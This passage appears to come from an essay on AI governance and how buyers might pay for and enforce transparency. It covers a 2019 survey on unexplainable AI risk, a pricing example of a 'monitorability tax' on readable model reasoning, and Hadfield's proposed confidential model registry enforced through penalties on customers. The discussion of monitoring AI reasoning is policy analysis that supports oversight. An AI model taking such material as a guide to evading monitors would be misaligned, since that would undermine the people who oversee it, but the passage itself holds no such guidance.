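Lambin and Raizonville cite a 2019 McKinsey survey of 2,360 company respondents in which 39 percent recognized a risk from AI systems they could not explain, but only 21 percent said they were working to reduce it. The survey predates today's language models and didn't cover what the companies would pay.

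The price would depend on the kind of transparency buyers wanted. In the earlier example of the monitorability tax, an answer with more readable reasoning cost 30 cents to produce instead of 20. If the developer sold the ordinary answer for 60 cents, it could sell the more readable one for 70 and make the same profit. A bank might well pay 17 percent more to be able to investigate mistakes. It would be much less likely to pay for readable weights if they raised the cost of producing an answer from one cent to between $1 and $10.

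A bank would also need access to the reasoning it had paid for, or a promise that the developer would show that reasoning to an auditor after an incident. Otherwise, the bank could not use or check what it had bought.

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes using buyers to enforce disclosure, even if the buyers don't care about disclosure themselves. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with the government and describe their size, training data, tests, and known capabilities and risks. The government would keep this information confidential so that developers could disclose it without revealing it to rivals. Commercial customers would face penalties for using a model without checking that its registration was valid, much as employers must check that a new employee is allowed to work.

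If the government suspended a registration, customers would have to stop using the model, which threatens far more of a developer's income than a $1 million fine. Hadfield's registry would at first require developers only to disclose information, not to meet a standard or pass a test. But a government could later ask for a model's monitorability scores on the same form, or refuse to register a model whose developer couldn't investigate its failures.
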